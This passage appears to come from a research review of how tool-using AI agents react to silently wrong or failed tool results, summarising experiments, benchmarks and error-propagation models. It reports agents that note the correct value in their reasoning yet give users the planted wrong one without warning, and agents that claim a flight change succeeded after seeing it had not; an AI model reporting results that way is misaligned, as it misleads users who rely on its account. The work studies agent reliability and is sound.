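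The type of calculation also mattered. Agents adopted 13.0% of the wrong results for additions but 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to estimate without a tool. The results for powers suggest that some models checked only the sign. A positive number raised to any power is positive, so a negative result must be wrong. Seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong results for powers, as expected if they accepted every positive result and rejected every negative one.

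Agents also trusted tool outputs more when the material was unfamiliar. They repeated 24.0% of the false claims about papers that existed before the models' training ended and 55.4% of those about newer papers. In search, the adoption rate rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. But the override rate stayed between 53% and 57%, so knowing a permanent fact gave the models little protection.

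For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also compared a wrong number from the code tool with the same number stated by the user. Agents adopted 40.2% of the numbers from the tool and 1.8% of those from the user. For search results, the source made little difference (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user). The prompt may explain part of the gap in the code test. Agents were instructed to use the tool to solve the problem, so some may have thought their job was to report its output. Asking agents to verify results or labeling a source as unreliable lowers adoption somewhat.

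### Larger and newer models

Larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, but not with every tool. GPT-5.4-mini adopted fewer than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano with all three tools, while GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B with code (58.0% against 54.6%). Letting a model reason before it answered usually reduced adoption. For Qwen3-235B, the rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% with search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with code.

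Models often accepted wrong results even for calculations they could do correctly on their own. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the calculations without a tool, but they gave up about half or more of those correct answers when the tool returned a wrong one. Resistance to wrong results from one tool also didn't carry over to another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers from code but 67.7% of the plausible wrong answers from search.

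Yang and colleagues also tried four frontier models on 90 of the search questions, with plausible wrong answers:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The sample is too small to rank the four models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval of the override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Still, all four used the planted answer about half the time.

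These are no longer the leading models. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on shortened results, models from autumn 2026 sometimes changed the wrong customer's account. But an agent has no prior knowledge of a customer's account to check the tool's output against, so these experiments don't show whether the newest models would also give up an answer they already know.

### Right answers in the reasoning

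An agent can accept a wrong result even after noticing a problem with it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers that used a planted value. For two Qwen3 models, they had the full text:

| Model, in code runs where it gave the wrong number | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
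| Qwen3-235B | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

In most of these runs, the model wrote down the correct number and then gave the user the wrong one. The first column probably overstates suspicion somewhat, because it also counts remarks about rounding or formatting. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a conflict in only 4.1% of such runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such doubts.

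Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that used a planted value included a warning that something might be wrong. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the figure is 1.5%.

### Results with and without an error message

Kraishan compared silent faults with explicit errors. Reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. A program injected at most one fault per trial. Another language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether the trial contained a fault.

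| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters for reading the other two. Agents often complained about results that were fine, so they would have complained about some of the wrong values by chance. If we assume a 26.8% chance of a groundless complaint in every trial, agents really noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the explicit errors:

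$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 0.44 \qquad\qquad \frac{91.3 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 0.88$$

The explicit errors were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. These require different responses, but agents noticed all three at almost the same rate (91.2% to 91.6%), which suggests that agents mainly react to the presence of an error message. Some of the wrong values contained clues, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Agents would presumably notice fewer faults in a count with no such clues.

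Reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, but the two results may be compatible. Kraishan counted only what the agent wrote in its message, so a model that mentioned a conflict only in its reasoning, as the Qwen3 models often did, would count as having missed it.

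Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found a similar gap under a stricter standard that generally required the agent to point out the defect. They tested five agents, two built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and one each on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. The best agent passed 29 of 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty results, and 39 of 40 with timeouts and similar faults. The worst passed 13 and 26. In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the figure from the 2011 census. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the result included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis.

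### When a misleading tool is worse than none

An agent that accepts wrong results may still be better off with the tool than without it, if the tool is usually right. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured both the benefit of correct results and the harm from misleading ones. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and varied only whether the tool returned correct results, misleading results or no information. The misleading results were passages about something else or, for the calculator, wrong numbers.

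From these scores one can work out how common misleading results would have to be before the tool did more harm than good. Let $C$ be the score with correct results, $M$ with misleading results and $N$ with none. If a share $q$ of tasks has misleading results throughout and the rest have correct ones, the average score with the tool is $(1-q)C + qM$. This equals $N$ when

$$q = \frac{C - N}{C - M}$$

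| Task and model | Correct results | No information | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| The same, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The scores in the first two rows measure how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, on a scale up to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. GPT-4o has a lower break-even share than Qwen2.5-7B on the same task because it answers more accurately without the search tool, so it gains less from a good tool and loses more to a bad one.

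Believing false information caused only part of the damage. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the passages were misleading, so it probably spent many runs searching without success. The damage also depended on how long the fault lasted. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when every result was correct. The models in this study are several generations old, and a current model would have different break-even points.

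### When it is reasonable to trust the tool

Suppose that a tool is right with probability $r$ and the agent, working alone, with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that they never make the same mistake, so they agree only when both are right. They then disagree with probability $1 - rp$, and the chance that the tool is right when they disagree is

$$\frac{r(1-p)}{1-rp}$$

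The chance that the agent is right is $p(1-r)/(1-rp)$. The tool is the better bet whenever $r(1-p)$ is larger than $p(1-r)$, which simplifies to $r > p$. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 questions would turn out like this:

| | Tool right 99% of the time | Tool right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 891 | 720 |
| Only the tool right | 99 | 80 |
| Only the agent right | 9 | 180 |
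| Both wrong | 1 | 20 |
| Tool right when they disagree | 99 of 109 (91%) | 80 of 280 (29%) |

An agent that is usually right should still give up its own answer when the tool is right more often. By this standard, many of the agents' decisions to accept the tool's answer over their own in the code test were sensible, and they were mistakes only because the researchers had broken the Python interpreter. The models solved 85.3% of the calculations alone, and a working interpreter makes far fewer arithmetic errors than they did.

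*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The tool was a mock-up that returned values contradicting what a model was likely to remember. Soni counted an answer as correct if it used the tool's value and as a failure if it ignored that value. An agent that relies on its memory therefore fails this test but would pass the one by Yang and colleagues.

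Three models took part in both studies:

| Model | Ignored the tool's value (Soni) | Adopted a plausible wrong answer from search (Yang and colleagues) | Adopted a slightly wrong number from code (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 72.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.7% | 66.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.3% | 61.4% | 48.4% |

These models tend to accept tool results, which gives them good scores in one study and bad scores in the other. In Soni's test, the agents had to answer without making further calls, so they had little chance to tell correct results from wrong ones. Of the 19 models, 17 ignored the tool's value in at most 5.5% of tasks. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B (11.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30.4%). Every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed more often by not calling the tool at all. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result properly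 in 86.3% of tasks.

Injection experiments also make faults far more common than they usually are. In the corrupted runs of Yang and colleagues, the tool was never right, so $r$ was zero. An agent that always trusts its tools would have an adoption rate of 100% in those runs, even if trusting them is the best policy in its normal work. Estimating how many answers go wrong in practice requires multiplying the measured rate by the frequency of faults. With an override rate of 56.4%, if one search in 1,000 returned a plausible wrong answer, the model would answer incorrectly on about one in 1,800 questions whose answers it knew. If one search in ten did, it would do so on about one in 18. The audits of real services don't provide the frequency of faults needed for this estimate.

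A single value of $r$ for each tool is also too crude. A service that ignores unknown filter names may be right almost every time the agent spells the name correctly and wrong almost every time it doesn't. The content of a result matters too. If code returns a negative number for 2.5 raised to some power, the agent can detect the error, however reliable Python usually is.

The calculation also doesn't justify keeping quiet about a disagreement, because even the tool that is right 99% of the time is wrong in about one disagreement out of eleven. An agent that reports the tool's answer could add that it had expected a different one. Almost none of the agents Yang and colleagues tested did this.

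## From noticing a wrong result to repairing it

Noticing that a tool result may be wrong is the first of four steps in recovery. The agent must then find the call that produced the result, obtain better evidence, and carry the correction into its final answer.

Suppose a user of the invented catalogue asks how much human liver tissue the institute holds. The agent fetches the number of samples and their average weight, 250 mg, and multiplies them. The service ignores the tissue filter and returns a count of 120 instead of 30, so the agent calculates a total of 30 grams instead of 7.5.

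| Step | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agent doubts the 30 grams because an older report gave less than 10 | It reports 30 grams |
| Find the source | It suspects the count | It suspects the average weight and fetches that again |
| Obtain better evidence | It lists the human samples and counts those from the liver | It repeats the same call and gets 120 again |
| Carry the correction through | It recalculates the total as 7.5 grams | It corrects the count to 30 but still reports 30 grams |

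Noticing a fault and recovering from it don't always go together. Kraishan scored them separately, counting a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and other records in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. The figures are close partly because they combine different types of fault. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool but recovered from it in only 39.9% of runs. They often missed a plausible wrong value, but the final state matched in 60.4% of those runs, about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). Within each type of fault, agents that noticed did recover more often, though some of that difference reflects which models notice more. A wrong number that the agent only tells the user doesn't affect the recovery score, because it changes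 no record.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 2,518 long runs, although it studied agents' own mistakes, not tool faults. Agents writing software often missed their mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment corrected them. Agents operating computers tended to notice their mistakes but not recover from them. Overall, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and never detected the mistake in 38.5% of them.

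### Finding the call that went wrong

Few experiments test whether agents can trace an error to a particular tool call. The closest evidence comes from asking models to read the record of a finished run and look for the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues had people mark that mistake and then asked six frontier models to find it. The best model found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. The team also trained a much smaller model on such records, and it did better, so the skill seems learnable.

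Early mistakes are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a program that diagnoses failed runs of coding agents. The program located 54% to 57% of errors that occurred near the middle of a run, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. Almost all the work after an early error depends on it, so there is little correct work to compare it with. The program often picked a later step, where the effects first became visible. An agent that traces a wrong total back to an early tool result has a similar problem, though it can repeat the call.

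### RITE: the same error for every agent

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested the remaining steps on e-commerce tasks, such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. They built the benchmark like this:

1. They took nine workflows, which are fixed sequences of tool calls that people had written for a company's services. They ran the workflows on inputs from real logs and recorded every call and output.
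2. In each recording, they chose a value that later steps depended on and cut the recording off at that point.
3. They made three versions of this history, in which the chosen value was correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by a visible failure such as an error message.
4. They gave an agent the user's request and one version of the history, and let it continue freely for up to 25 steps.

The benchmark has 167 chosen values, or units, and therefore 501 test cases. In 147 units the chosen value is in a tool's output, and in the other 20 it is in the input to a later call. Repeating the original call returns the correct data, so an agent can always repair the error. Ten models attempted all 501 cases, and another model judged whether each final answer completed the task. These are the ranges across the ten models:

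| Value in the history | Agent noticed a problem | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72–83% |
| Silently wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Visible failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

Claude Opus 4.8 handled silent errors best, but its success rate still fell from 76.5% with correct values to 40.3% with silently wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest success rate with correct values, 82.7%, but fell to 32.7% when the values were silently wrong.

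An agent counts as having noticed a wrong result only if it mentions a related problem in its reasoning and then acts on it, for example by repeating the call or consulting another tool. An agent that has doubts but carries on, as many did in the code test by Yang and colleagues, counts as not having noticed.

### Where the repairs failed

On average, the agents noticed about 24% of the silent errors. They repeated the call that had produced the wrong value in only 147 of the 1,575 valid runs with a silent error (9%). The repeated call returned the correct value in 87 of those runs, and in the other 60 it returned something that matched neither the correct value nor the original wrong one. Agents that noticed the problem succeeded in 65.5% of runs when they repeated the call and 38.7% when they didn't.

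About a third of the runs with a silent error succeeded, although only 6% retrieved the correct value by repeating the call, so most of the successful agents must have reached an acceptable answer another way. A model judged that 146 of the 167 wrong values would change the business conclusion, and counting only those barely changed the results.

Zhang and colleagues also read failed runs in which the agent had obtained usable evidence. Some agents replaced the evidence with a rule of thumb. Others altered it while choosing between options. For example, one agent merged two topics when told to select one. Others used the corrected value but added unsupported claims.

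In one run, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last comment in the opening warm-up of a live broadcast. The time interval in its history was 140 seconds late. The next call failed for an unrelated reason, a missing identifier, so the agent requested the interval again and received the correct one, repairing the error without noticing it. It then fetched the right comments but found no data about the stages of the broadcast. Instead of using the interval it had just recovered, it assumed that a warm-up lasts ten minutes and picked a comment from the second minute. The correct interval was an hour long, which is a lot for a warm-up, so the assumption was not absurd.

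In another run, GLM-5.2 had to decide whether a user was more interested in finance or pets. The user's history listed an article about stocks under "Pet" and "Cat". The agent checked the user's videos and found comedy and daily life, but nothing about finance or pets. It treated the lack of finance videos as support for pets and recommended cat food and litter. Although it had looked for more evidence, it used that evidence to build on the wrong category and never checked whether the category was correct.

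### Which errors did the most damage

The results varied widely by type of error. The last column gives success with the wrong value as a share of success with the correct one.

| Type of wrong value | Noticed | Succeeded | Share of normal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category that is too broad or too narrow | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| A neighbouring category | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| A number from a neighbouring range | 34% | 22% | 30% |
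| A similar term with a different meaning | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| A wrong attribute of the right person or item | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| A similar but different person or item | 26% | 51% | 61% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong categories are hard to notice because they look wrong only in context. For example, the word "blockchain" is suspicious only if the agent knows that the user mostly watches local sports. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often but still did badly with them. Each row covers only 17 to 40 values. The researchers left out stale data because the agent would have had no evidence that it was stale.

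Agents noticed early errors more often than late ones, but they succeeded in only 31% of runs with an early error, compared with 40% of runs with a late one. After an early error, an agent has more steps left in which the wrong value, or an incomplete repair, can do damage. However, only 13 of the 167 values were late, while 128 were early.

The success rates are uncertain because the judge was stricter than people. Six participants reviewed 100 runs, three to each run, with the correct evidence in front of them. The majority accepted 89 of the answers, while the judge accepted 69. Because the majority rejected only 11 answers, it must have accepted at least 26 of the 37 from runs that contained a silent error. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some participants were too lenient, but users might also be satisfied more often than the benchmark implies. The comparison between the three versions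 is more reliable because the judge applied the same standard to all of them.

### The State Checker

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would do better if they checked more by adding a step called the State Checker. Before using any tool result, the model had to treat it as possibly unreliable and consider whether to verify it. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 repeated 81 of the 167 units with this step.

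All three models noticed more errors and repeated the original call more often. GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often as before. Success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise. So it was easier to make the models look for errors than to make them use what they found. Even the gains in success depended on the repeated call returning correct data.

### ToolMaze: an error on each agent's own path

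In ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, agents start from nothing and meet the fault as they work. It has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools, with 100 tasks for each of four structures:

| Structure | Ways around a faulty tool |
|---|---|
| Single chain | None, so the agent must repeat the call or stop |
| Simple substitutes | Another tool, or a few tools, can do the same step |
| Substitute routes | A different series of tools can replace the one with the fault |
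| Several branches | More than one part of the task has substitutes |

Each task has one version without faults and four faulty versions, one for each combination of explicit or implicit and transient or permanent faults. If several tools can do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

The recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent met the fault:

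$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs with a valid recovery}}{\text{runs that met the fault}}$$

A valid recovery means repeating the call if the fault is transient, taking another route, or stopping if no route exists. These are the average rates for nine models, with a prompt that warned them about failures:

| | Explicit fault | Implicit fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
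| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |

The average difference is about 37 percentage points, but it is smaller for permanent faults because agents often failed to recover even from the explicit ones. The researchers told the model that wrote the implicit faults to make each one detectable by common sense, and gave examples such as a price of −$50 or Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing.

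Agents that noticed such a fault didn't always respond correctly. In one single-chain task, a date converter kept returning corrupted data. The agent recognised the corruption but called the next tool when it should have stopped. Stopping seems to be particularly difficult. With permanent implicit faults and the warning, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 47% of the tasks that had simple substitutes, but stopped correctly in only 6% of single chains.

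Larger models were not much better at recovering from faults. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. Six models from several developers are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

### Ability and habit

Zhu and colleagues also ran the faulty tasks with a plain prompt that didn't mention failures. The other prompt warned that tools may return unexpected data and told the agent to consider whether each result was coherent and usable. It didn't identify the faulty result. These are the success rates for five of the models:

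| Model | No fault, plain prompt | Transient implicit fault, plain prompt | Same fault, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 12.00% | 25.50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently recognise and repair many of these faults, but it rarely did so without a warning. For this model, much of the problem was habit. MiniMax M2.7 gained nothing, so it may lack the ability or need a stronger prompt. Besides the warning, the prompt mentioned that different combinations of tools might work, and its sample failure report referred to a retry. These hints may account for some of the gain.

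A shorter instruction had no such effect. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected. The models detected 59.6% of the plausible wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. These values were harder to spot than ToolMaze's faults, which may explain why the instruction didn't help.

Agents may also neglect an available check that works well. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 maths problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each run. They compared a compulsory review of the finished answer with two optional checks.

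| Check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory review | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The agents called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs with a corrupted result, and all seven answers were correct. They called the other optional check in 19 of 55 runs, and 18 of those answers were correct. They may have called a checker mainly when the error was easy to see, so these figures don't show how well the checkers would do if agents always used them. The set-up also contributed to the perfect scores, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and a repeated call returned the right value. In 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory review, the agent repeated the call.

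### Knowing where to look next

An agent that knows a result is wrong may still fail to find a better source. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) studied this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with implicit faults. When their program detected a suspicious result, it attached a notice. The notice named the violated property, such as that a price should be positive, and listed tools that might help. Across four models, the notices raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, even though the standard prompt already included an instruction to inspect unexpected results.

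In a further test with two models, a notice without the list of tools did no better than no notice at all. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The list contained only tools that the agent could already call, so it helped by drawing attention to the relevant ones. Even with the full notice, 230 of the 320 runs in the main test failed.

### What each benchmark can compare

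RITE is suited to comparing how well models handle a given error. Every agent meets the same error after the same history, so a model can't do better because it avoided the error or gathered more evidence beforehand. Comparing the matched versions also shows how much of the damage comes from the missing error signal. But the wrong value comes at the end of the history, so RITE hardly tests whether an agent can trace an error to an earlier call. The agent also didn't create that history, so RITE can't show how often it would reach that point on its own.

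In ToolMaze, the agent chooses its own calls from the start. ToolMaze is therefore suited to measuring how many tasks an agent will finish when its tools fail in a certain way, but its recovery rates are harder to compare between models. In tasks with substitute routes and a transient explicit fault, for example, Qwen3.5-35B recovered in 64 of 75 runs (85.3%) and GLM-5.1 in 80 of 98 (81.6%), but Qwen3.5-35B completed far fewer tasks (42% against 73%). Qwen3.5-35B met the fault less often, probably because many of its runs had already gone wrong, and the runs that did reach the fault may have been its better ones.

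The success rates of the two benchmarks are not comparable either, because they define success differently. ToolMaze requires the agent to repeat the faulty call or take another route, while RITE judges only the final answer, which an agent can get right without repairing the wrong value. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 12.0% of ToolMaze tasks with a transient implicit fault and 32.7% of RITE's cases with a silent error. ToolMaze's faults were meant to be obvious and RITE's plausible, but the lower rate on ToolMaze doesn't mean that obvious errors are harder to handle.

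## How one wrong result spreads through later steps

An agent that accepts a wrong result may use it in several later steps. Suppose a user asks the agent to plan a study of the institute's human liver samples and order a $40 test kit for each one. The catalogue fails to apply the tissue filter and returns 120 samples instead of 30.

| Where the count goes | With the wrong count | With the correct count |
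|---|---|---|
| An argument to the next call | A supplier's tool quotes $4,800 for 120 kits | It quotes $1,200 for 30 kits |
| A premise in a plan | The agent chooses a study design that needs at least 100 samples | It chooses a smaller design |
| A line in a summary | "The catalogue holds 120 human liver samples" | "The catalogue holds 30" |
| An action | The agent orders 120 kits | It orders 30 |

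The only error is in the catalogue. The supplier's quote is correct for 120 kits, so checking it would not reveal the error. By the end, the number 120 appears in a quote, a plan and a summary. All three depend on the same count, so they don't corroborate it, though they can appear to.

### What enlarges or absorbs an error

Multiplying by the price turns an error of 90 samples into an error of $3,600, but the quote, like the count, is still four times the correct amount. Subtraction can increase that factor. If other researchers have reserved 25 of the samples, the agent calculates that 95 are free when only 5 are, which is 19 times the correct number.

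Filters and choices can turn a small error into a very different result. If the agent keeps only institutes with at least 100 samples, an outdated count of 98 removes one that now has 102. Later steps use only the remaining institutes, so they are unlikely to reveal the mistake. An error is worse when it leads to an action that can't be reversed, as when the Schiaparelli Mars lander released its parachute too early because of a wrong altitude estimate.

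Some errors do no harm because the agent never uses the wrong value, or because the correct value would have led to the same choice. Later evidence can also expose an error, for instance if a packing list shows only 30 tubes, but this helps only if the agent acts on it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. Most of the original errors were bad decisions by the agents or things they made up, not tool faults, but they spread in a similar way. An error typically passed through five recorded steps before the failure became visible. In 68 of the runs, something the agents received or wrote had contradicted the error by then. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. Even when agents responded to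 a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so these figures can't show how often contradictory evidence prevents a failure. They also had a language model label the runs and did not measure its agreement with human readers.

### What a summary leaves out

While the full history is in the prompt, the agent can trace the 120 to a particular call and repeat or change that call. This becomes harder once the harness replaces the history with a summary (compaction). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps.

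*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions that the coding agent Codex uses for compaction. They require the summary to include progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data, but not where each piece of data came from. A summary that follows them could therefore state that the catalogue holds 120 human liver samples without recording the query. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes this as a loss of causal structure. The history shows which call produced an output and which decision followed from it, but a prose summary merges calls, outputs and decisions into a narrative.

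A summary may also drop the number and keep only a conclusion, such as that there are enough samples for the larger study. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that compaction tends to discard exact values and exceptions first. If the agent later learned the correct count, it would have no earlier number to compare it with.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found that 83% of failed runs with one widely used compaction program could be traced to an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Most of these entries had no support in the environment's output, so the model writing the summary had presumably added them. The agent couldn't distinguish them from recorded facts. Min and Chen propose deleting entries that have no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This would remove many invented entries but keep the 120, which has a source.

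### The chance that a fault remains

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the number of results. Suppose each result is silently wrong with probability $q$, and the agent catches a wrong one with probability $c$. A given result is then an uncaught fault with probability $q(1-c)$. If faults are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ results is an uncaught fault is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

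For $q = 0.01$, or one wrong result in a hundred, this gives:

| Results used | No checking | Half of faults caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 18% |

The 1% rate is only an illustration, and the formula also counts harmless faults. If only one in five uncaught faults affects the outcome, the chance of at least one harmful fault in 50 unchecked results is about 10%, compared with 39% for a fault of any kind.

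Real faults are often correlated. An agent that misspells a filter name once may misspell it in every call. Suppose the 50 results come from five services, ten from each, and each service is either right every time or wrong every time. With the same 1% risk per service, the chance of any fault is only about 5%, but a single faulty service would corrupt ten results. Checking that related counts add up can also miss a fault, because counts from the same outdated copy always add up.

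The formula also ignores what happens after a fault enters. In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) model the total distortion that accumulates over a series of tool calls. They prove that in their model it grows in proportion to the number of calls, not exponentially, and conclude that returning to the sources about every nine steps is enough to control it. This is consistent with the table, since the expected number of uncaught faults, $nq(1-c)$, also grows in proportion to $n$. But even a modest total can include a wrong number that leads to an irreversible order.

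### One wrong argument in the first call

To measure how much damage an error does, researchers need to know how the same task would have gone without it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one run of each pair, a program changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool worked correctly, so the agent received an accurate result for the wrong value.

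A second program recalculated the correct result for each task. It then checked the agent's calls, its changes to stored data and the values in its answer.

| Pairs of runs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with it | Increase, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs, 7 models | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points (18.4 to 25.5) |
| The 376 pairs in which the altered run called tools without errors | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0) |

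The first row includes 351 pairs in which neither run executed any tool, so the wrong argument could not have spread. This often happened because the model wrote a final answer together with a tool call, and the harness accepted the answer before running the call. The second row is closer to the effect of an error that reaches the agent, but the comparison is less rigorous because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened in the altered run.

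Of the 516 tasks that agents completed correctly without the change, 286 (55%) went wrong with it. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Another 39 ended in a refusal, so not every failure gave the user a false answer. There were also 47 tasks that went wrong only in the unaltered run, since results vary between runs anyway.

The measured increase depended heavily on the scoring method. A panel of three language models scored the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points (−0.2 to 5.6). These judges compared each answer with a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't include the temperature. In earlier versions of the study, first posted in April 2026, Gurram estimated that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62, but later withdrew the estimate. The calculation had treated failed calls as a sign of spreading,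 although in most of those runs the wrong value had never reached a tool.

The size of the effect could be quite different for a current agent, because the models are old and the harness didn't show them the tools' parameter names. When Gurram gave GPT-4o-mini the names, its accuracy with unaltered arguments rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Wrong values as inputs to later calls

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows wrong values from one tool call to the next. Its 327 retail tasks each require at least five calls, and later calls rely on values from earlier ones. The researchers replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones but always left another route to the answer. Some replacements returned error messages, some returned impossible values, such as a refund status of "tuna", and others had a similar name to the original tool but a different function, which their descriptions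 disclosed.

The benchmark rejects any call that uses a value from an unreliable tool. These rejections averaged 11.99% of all attempted calls with silent faults, 9.67% with explicit errors and 9.89% with the misleading tools. The figures are close, but they don't measure how likely an agent is to reuse a given wrong value, because the denominator includes calls that had nothing to do with a fault. Every condition also includes other unreliable tools, which probably account for most of the rejections with explicit errors, because agents never passed on the error messages themselves.

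Liu and colleagues also traced what four models did after calling a faulty tool. The models used the returned value as an argument in a later call in 42.2% of cases with a silent fault and in none with an explicit error. The rate for silent faults was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Since the wrong values were meant to be impossible or contrary to common knowledge, agents might well reuse ordinary wrong numbers more often. The experiment can't show how much further the wrong values would have spread, because the benchmark stopped them at the next call.

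### What the agent had seen when it went wrong

An agent can pass on the same wrong result for different reasons. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to change a flight reservation. The tool returns a success message, but the reservation stays the same. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, finds it unchanged, and ignores this evidence when it tells the user that the flight has changed.

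He and colleagues tested five models with this fault and three others in simulated airline and retail tasks. They used only cases in which the agent could have discovered the truth before relying on the wrong information. With the false success message, models differed greatly in whether they did so:

| Model | Saw the truth before relying on the change | Saw it only afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
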